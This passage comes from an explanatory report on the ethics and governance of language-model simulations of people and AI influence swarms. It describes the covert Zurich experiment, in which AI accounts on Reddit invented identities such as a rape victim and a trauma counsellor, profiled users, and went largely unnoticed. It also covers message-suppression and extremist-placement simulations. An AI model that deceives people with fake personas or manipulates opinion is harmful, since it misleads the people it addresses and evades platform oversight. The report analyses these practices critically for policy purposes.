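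More accurate simulations would make honest mistakes less likely, but they could also make manipulation more effective. Support for improving them therefore depends partly on whether someone worries more about mistakes or propaganda.

### Is there really agreement on the ethics?

Anthis and colleagues believe there is "more agreement than it seems" about whether researchers should use simulated people. Most of the criticism they have seen concerns inaccuracy, which better simulations could fix. They say objections that would apply even to accurate simulations tend to be against replacing people entirely, which they have not seen anyone propose. They expect most researchers in the field to agree that AI should not completely replace human subjects.

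Their example of such an objection comes from *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), in which Agnew and colleagues reviewed 16 proposals and products for using language models in place of human participants. They judged ten to be in favour with few or no reservations, five to be mixed and one to be critical. The most common reason for replacing people was speed, cited in 14 of the 16.

Perhaps nobody in this debate wants to abolish research on people, but many have proposed replacing human participants in particular studies. Agnew and colleagues object to that too. They say, in a passage quoted by Anthis and colleagues, that researchers should ask people whether they want to give up their part in the work before turning entirely to technology.

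Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might solve some problems, such as invented facts and poor coverage of minority opinions, but other problems would remain even if the answers were accurate. People who take part in a study can refuse to answer, object to the questions, or report unethical research to a regulator or a journalist. Replacing them with simulated participants removes these checks and gives the researcher more power over the people being represented.

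Agnew and colleagues also argue that simulated answers are harder to understand than people's answers. Suppose an alien nudges a computer mouse and registers a "2" on a scale for comparing two websites. The researcher can't conclude that the alien preferred the first one. We interpret other people's answers partly by imagining ourselves in their place. We can't do this with an alien, and Agnew and colleagues think we can do it only to a limited extent with a language model. This is a good reason not to treat simulated answers as evidence of what people experience. It is a less convincing reason not to use them only for prediction, since a forecast can be useful even if nobody can identify with the model that produced it.

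Objections about participation are strongest in politics. *Justice After Identity* (2026) uses the term "technocratic ventriloquism" for representing people without giving them a voice or any way to hold the system to account, and argues that the people affected must be able to correct how a model portrays them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey data from a real public deliberation and concludes that simulated participants should not stand in for the public in policy decisions. Luo and colleagues add that a simulation can make a political question, such as what a society owes its citizens, look like a technical one that only modellers can answer.

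These objections apply to a suggestion by Anthis and colleagues that researchers could eventually run complete studies on simulated people where human research is possible but impractical, for example because a student or a researcher in a poor country can't afford it. Such a study would leave out people who could have taken part. But expensive human research also leaves people out, since wealthy institutions do most of it and tend to study people in rich Western countries. Anthis and colleagues themselves point out that people who earn money as research participants would lose some of that income.

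The two sides are closest on experiments that nobody should run on people. Agnew and colleagues left simulated societies such as Smallville out of their review, and they accept that the practical faults of today's models don't weaken the case for protecting participants from harm. Few people would volunteer for an attempt to make them violent, so a radicalisation study with simulated participants excludes hardly anyone who would want to take part. But if a government used the results to decide whom to watch, the people it watched would have good reason to want a say.

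### How papers describe their own risks

Many papers on simulated people include a short statement about how others could misuse the work. These statements differ a great deal in detail.

| Work | Misuse it names | Advice or caution it gives |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* | Crowds of fake users; disinformation tailored to particular groups | None in its ethics section |
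| *HumanLLM* | Manipulation and social engineering | Monitor use; avoid political messaging |
| Chen and colleagues | Refining extremist prompts; finding the best places in a network to use them | Don't read the results as direct evidence about real societies |
| Zhang and colleagues | Targeted persuasion or manipulation at scale | Ethical review, transparency and privacy safeguards |
| Olejnik and colleagues | None | Don't read the results as estimates of real persuasion |

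The statements name possible harms without estimating how likely or large they are. Some also don't mention which of the paper's experiments would be most useful to a manipulator.

Zhang and colleagues, who simulated discussions on Chinese social media, devote one sentence to misuse. Yet one of their experiments resembles a test that a campaigner might run to decide whether to suppress a rival's message or contradict it. They took an influential outside message from each real discussion and simulated what followed with the message, without it, and with a message taking the opposite side. When the original message was present, the most common attitude in the simulation matched the real one on 66% of the days compared, averaged over three models. This fell to 43% when they removed the message and 36% when they reversed it. These figures may be a poor guide for a campaigner, because the real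 discussions all included the original message, so there are no real outcomes to check the other two versions against.

The statement by Chen and colleagues is more closely tied to their experiments, since the paper includes a small test of where in a network extremists have the most effect. In a simulated epidemic, the researchers placed extremists at random, in the best-connected positions or in a cluster. When agents who received the message kept passing it on, placement hardly mattered, with average shifts between 3.11 and 3.16 points on a seven-point scale. When agents could stop passing it on, the best-connected positions produced a shift of 3.66 points, compared with 3.15 for random ones. An attacker would learn little from this, since anyone running a campaign would already prefer well-connected accounts.

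IO Factory is the closest of these projects to a working influence operation, but the paper by Olejnik and colleagues has no section on ethics or misuse. The paper's warning about real persuasion concerns only the simulator's validity, and a simulator that fails to measure persuasion can still help someone organise a campaign. The team also doesn't say whether it will release the code, although it proposes developing the simulator into shared research infrastructure. Ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain the lack of a section on misuse, because three of the researchers had described that danger in *Science* seven months earlier.

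## What limits apply to this research and to its misuse?

Most of the rules that apply to simulated people and AI swarms were written for other purposes. Universities review experiments on human participants, AI companies forbid some uses of their models, and EU law bans some forms of manipulation. Researchers have proposed measures to cover what these rules miss, but few are in force.

### An experiment on people who didn't know

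Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a delta to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers randomly assigned posts to three treatments, according to their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). In the generic treatment, language models received only the post. In the personalised treatment, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas.

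The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a language model picked one in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but the accounts still posted invented personal histories. In *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum, the CMV Mod Team (2025) listed a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the accounts' personas. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity.

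According to the draft, 18% of personalised comments, 17% of generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model earned a delta, compared with 3% of ordinary users' comments. The comparison with people is rough because the human figure covers whatever users chose to post, including careless replies. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered because the posts were later deleted. The comparison between treatments is fairer. The gap of about one percentage point between personalised and generic comments could easily be due to chance, so profiling people without their knowledge, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, brought no detectable gain.

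The draft states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. However, the university said the committee had reviewed a project of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation and had warned that the one using chatbots in online forums would be "exceptionally" challenging, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the committee's three recommendations: justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

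The researchers ignored the committee's advice about rules by posting undisclosed AI comments, which ChangeMyView bans. They could do so because the advice was not legally binding. The moderators also say that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again.

The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum in April, and also filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate to their importance. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist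 at the University of Colorado, who disagreed about the risks and called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The moderators had hoped that not publishing the study would discourage others from repeating the experiment. The researchers lost the credit for a journal article, but the draft and the comments are still available online.

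### When researchers can do without consent

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, sets out the usual conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth it. Researchers must also tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission too, as a researcher needs a school's permission to run a study there. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category.

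*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists similar conditions in US regulations, which also require that conducting research without consent does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

The Zurich researchers' main defence was that no other method would work, since people who know they are in a persuasion study may behave differently. Other methods have come closer to an answer than this implies. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent from all participants, and three separate bodies approved their plans. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which had an ethics board's approval, studied covert influence by giving a chatbot a hidden incentive. It avoided extreme subjects and told participants about the incentive at the end. But neither experiment shows how people respond to a stranger on a forum who they think is human,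 so the gap in knowledge was real. Hurst's conditions would allow some secret experiments to fill it, but not one that uses invented rape victims.

### Research with no human participants

An ethics committee that protects participants has little to review when a study has no human participants. The extremists in the simulated election and the civilians in IO Factory can't be harmed, give consent or withdraw. By similar reasoning, Jaidka and Ahmed's study was exempt from ethics review because it analysed "non-human" public posts without identifying information. But the posts were replies to real people, and 46% of them referred to someone's politics, background or other characteristics.

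Simulated people may also be based on real ones, as in the studies by Park's and Orlando's teams. Ethics review can protect these real people's privacy, but researchers who use public posts often don't mention such review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the papers it examined that used Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or a related term.

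Even a full ethics review would probably overlook misuse by outsiders. Under US regulations, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study. A board could therefore approve interviews for a simulator without asking whether a propagandist might later test messages on it.

Sen and colleagues propose better rules for what they call social challenge studies, by analogy with medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In those trials, researchers must show that no safer method would do, use the lowest effective dose and consider the risk to third parties. The last requirement would be a useful addition to online research, because a bot's comment can affect people who read it without replying. The proposal concerns studies that expose people or working systems to harm. A simulation of radicalisation exposes neither,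 so it would need a separate review of how others could use the results.

### Who gets the code and the agents

Researchers who release everything make their work easy to check. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes with code, data and an online demonstration in which visitors can try to persuade a simulated person. Critics can find errors in such a model or replace one of its assumptions, but the researchers can't stop campaigners from using it too.

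Releasing a model is also hard to undo. In 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model, GPT-4chan, on millions of posts from a 4chan board known for extremist content, and let it post there without revealing that the posts were machine-generated. He also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The site later removed it but could not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

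Park's team planned staged access for its interview-based agents. Anyone would be able to get combined answers to a fixed set of tasks, such as the share of agents who agree with a survey statement. Researchers who wanted individual agents' answers to their own questions would first have to pass a review. This would protect the people behind the agents, whose life stories could otherwise leak through the answers. It would also prevent a campaigner from testing many drafts of a message on the agents unnoticed.

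Staged access can't stop someone from paying for similar interviews and building their own agents. Applicants can also mislead reviewers about why they want to compare a set of messages. If reviewers are too strict, outsiders can't check the work. Staged access is therefore most worthwhile for simulators that have proved good at ranking messages or evading detectors.

### When a government uses a simulation

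Wu and colleagues want papers to report how much simulated people vary and to limit their claims accordingly. This would help an official who reads the paper, but not people whom the simulation affects and who never see the paper.

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations in policy. Suppose a city wants to simulate how disabled tenants would respond to a change in housing benefit. The preconditions would work as follows:

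- **No false neutrality.** The city could not present a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. It would have to check the results against what disabled tenants say about their lives, as well as official records, and state which behaviour the model can't capture. If it couldn't do this, it would have to leave the group out and say so prominently.
- **Participation.** Tenants would help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone built the model. Asking them to comment on finished results would not be enough. They would also get the results in plain language and a formal chance to dispute them.
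- **Accountability.** The official record would name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated the model. The city could not control the validation of a simulation it had ordered, and tenants would have a way to challenge its use.

The third precondition has a legal purpose. Luo and colleagues point out that US discrimination law depends on tracing a decision to an identifiable party, which is hard if the important choices are hidden in a model's design.

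They also want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports". Each report would cover who built the simulation, whom they consulted, how they validated it and who should interpret it. Developers would update the report as governments used the simulation, and would record the simulation's failures.

These proposed measures are all voluntary. They would make honest mistakes easier to catch, and Luo and colleagues think even voluntary guidelines could work because few people currently build such simulations. That argument will weaken if the market for synthetic audiences keeps growing. Luo and colleagues also go too far in proposing to treat any conflict between a model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, because people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. Researchers should respond to a conflict by investigating both the model and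 the reports.

The preconditions would do least to prevent deliberate misuse. A secret police unit won't invite the people it watches to help design its simulation, and a political campaign that tests messages privately isn't making public policy.

### What AI companies forbid

Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's 2025 usage policies restrict disinformation and false online engagement, and require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system. Anthropic also forbids influence operations. Both companies have closed accounts for breaking their policies, including those behind the Russian operation Dark Clark and the fake accounts linked to the MEK.

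Companies can enforce their usage policies only when they notice misuse. The Zurich experiment ran largely on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose policies didn't stop it. 404 Media found that the instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that those users had given informed consent. A company that sees only such a request can't easily check whether the claim is true. Companies also can't enforce their policies on open models, which the Iranian and Chinese campaigns used.

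Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will require. The main developers have treated manipulation differently:

| Company | Decision about manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation to its framework's critical capabilities in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Dropped persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks in April 2025, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse |
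| Anthropic | Left persuasion out of its commitments in October 2024, judging that it was not yet well enough understood |

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Testing models against a threshold like this could delay the release of an exceptionally manipulative one, but it would be less useful against swarms, whose danger comes from the number of accounts and how they coordinate. The tests also apply only to a company's own models, not to open models that someone else has made more persuasive.

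The EU has made these differences matter less. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. All three companies signed it. Signing is voluntary, but EU law requires these developers to assess serious risks.

### What European law covers

The ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques are banned only if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35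 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A companion chatbot that tricked lonely users into handing over their savings would probably meet all of these conditions. A chatbot that used misleading facts to shift someone's view of a tax by ten points might not, because a changed opinion isn't necessarily a decision and the harm to that person may be slight. The harm from an influence operation is often spread thinly across millions of people, which makes it hard to prove under a rule like this.

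The disclosure duties in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, though providers of older systems have some extra time to add machine-readable marks to what those systems generate. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Those who use AI to produce deepfakes must disclose it, and so must those who publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest. AI-written text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The articles that an Iranian operation placed with real news outlets might therefore have needed no label, if the editors reviewed them properly.

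Disclosure requirements can make honest companies more open, but a covert foreign operation has a strong incentive to ignore them. Labels also don't remove a message's effect, since voters in the election experiments changed their views even though they knew they were talking to AI. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude from the Zurich comments that disclosure alone is not enough, and suggest auditing how AI systems establish their credibility.

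The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A society of simulated people in a laboratory is therefore largely outside the Act. A secret experiment on a public forum is a harder case, especially if it relies on commercial models not built solely for research. Another exemption covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not apply to an army that tested propaganda on a simulated population.

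### What platforms could do

Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the Zurich researchers' 34 original accounts within two weeks, according to The Washington Post. The other 13 kept posting for months, and the researchers' draft reports that no user ever voiced a suspicion that AI had written their comments. Reddit says it has since improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But it asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects a bot, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

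Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for coordinated or fake accounts instead of judging whether posts are true. The table shows some of their proposals.

| Proposal | What it could stop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constant monitoring for coordinated accounts, with public audits | Networks whose accounts behave too much alike | Swarms can learn to imitate real grassroots movements |
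| Stronger proof that accounts belong to people | Cheap creation of fake accounts in bulk | Many people lack identification, and attackers can hijack verified accounts |
| Optional labels on posts that probably come from a swarm | Readers mistaking a swarm for a crowd | Swarms can file false reports about their opponents |
| No revenue from content spread by swarms | Operations run for profit | State-backed operations don't need the revenue |
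| An "AI Influence Observatory" of researchers, charities and international bodies | Slow and scattered responses to campaigns | It needs data that platforms may not want to share |

Proof of identity would not have stopped the Zurich experiment, because a researcher could have passed the check and then let a model write the comments. Small subscription fees, another proposal, would mainly deter large and poorly funded operations. At $1 per account per month, the 34 Zurich accounts would have cost $34 a month and a swarm of 10,000 would cost $10,000 a month, which a government could easily afford.

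Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will act voluntarily, so they suggest that advertising markets and app stores could exclude platforms that don't comply. The observatory is still only a proposal, but independent monitoring already has some legal support in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to certain data.

Giving governments a larger role also creates risks. Schroeder and colleagues warn that officials could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms, and that real-name policies could expose dissidents and whistleblowers. They are most cautious about defensive AI agents that would reply to propaganda with counter-messages, because a government could use these agents to drown out its critics. They would allow them only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation,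 and a clear label on every message.

Even a detector built in good faith could give a government an excuse to silence people. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a swarm, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 800 swarm accounts and 9,990 others, so about 93% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. People organising a protest are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they share the same links and slogans at the same time. Public audits could reveal such errors, but only if the auditors are independent of the government that wants the accounts removed.
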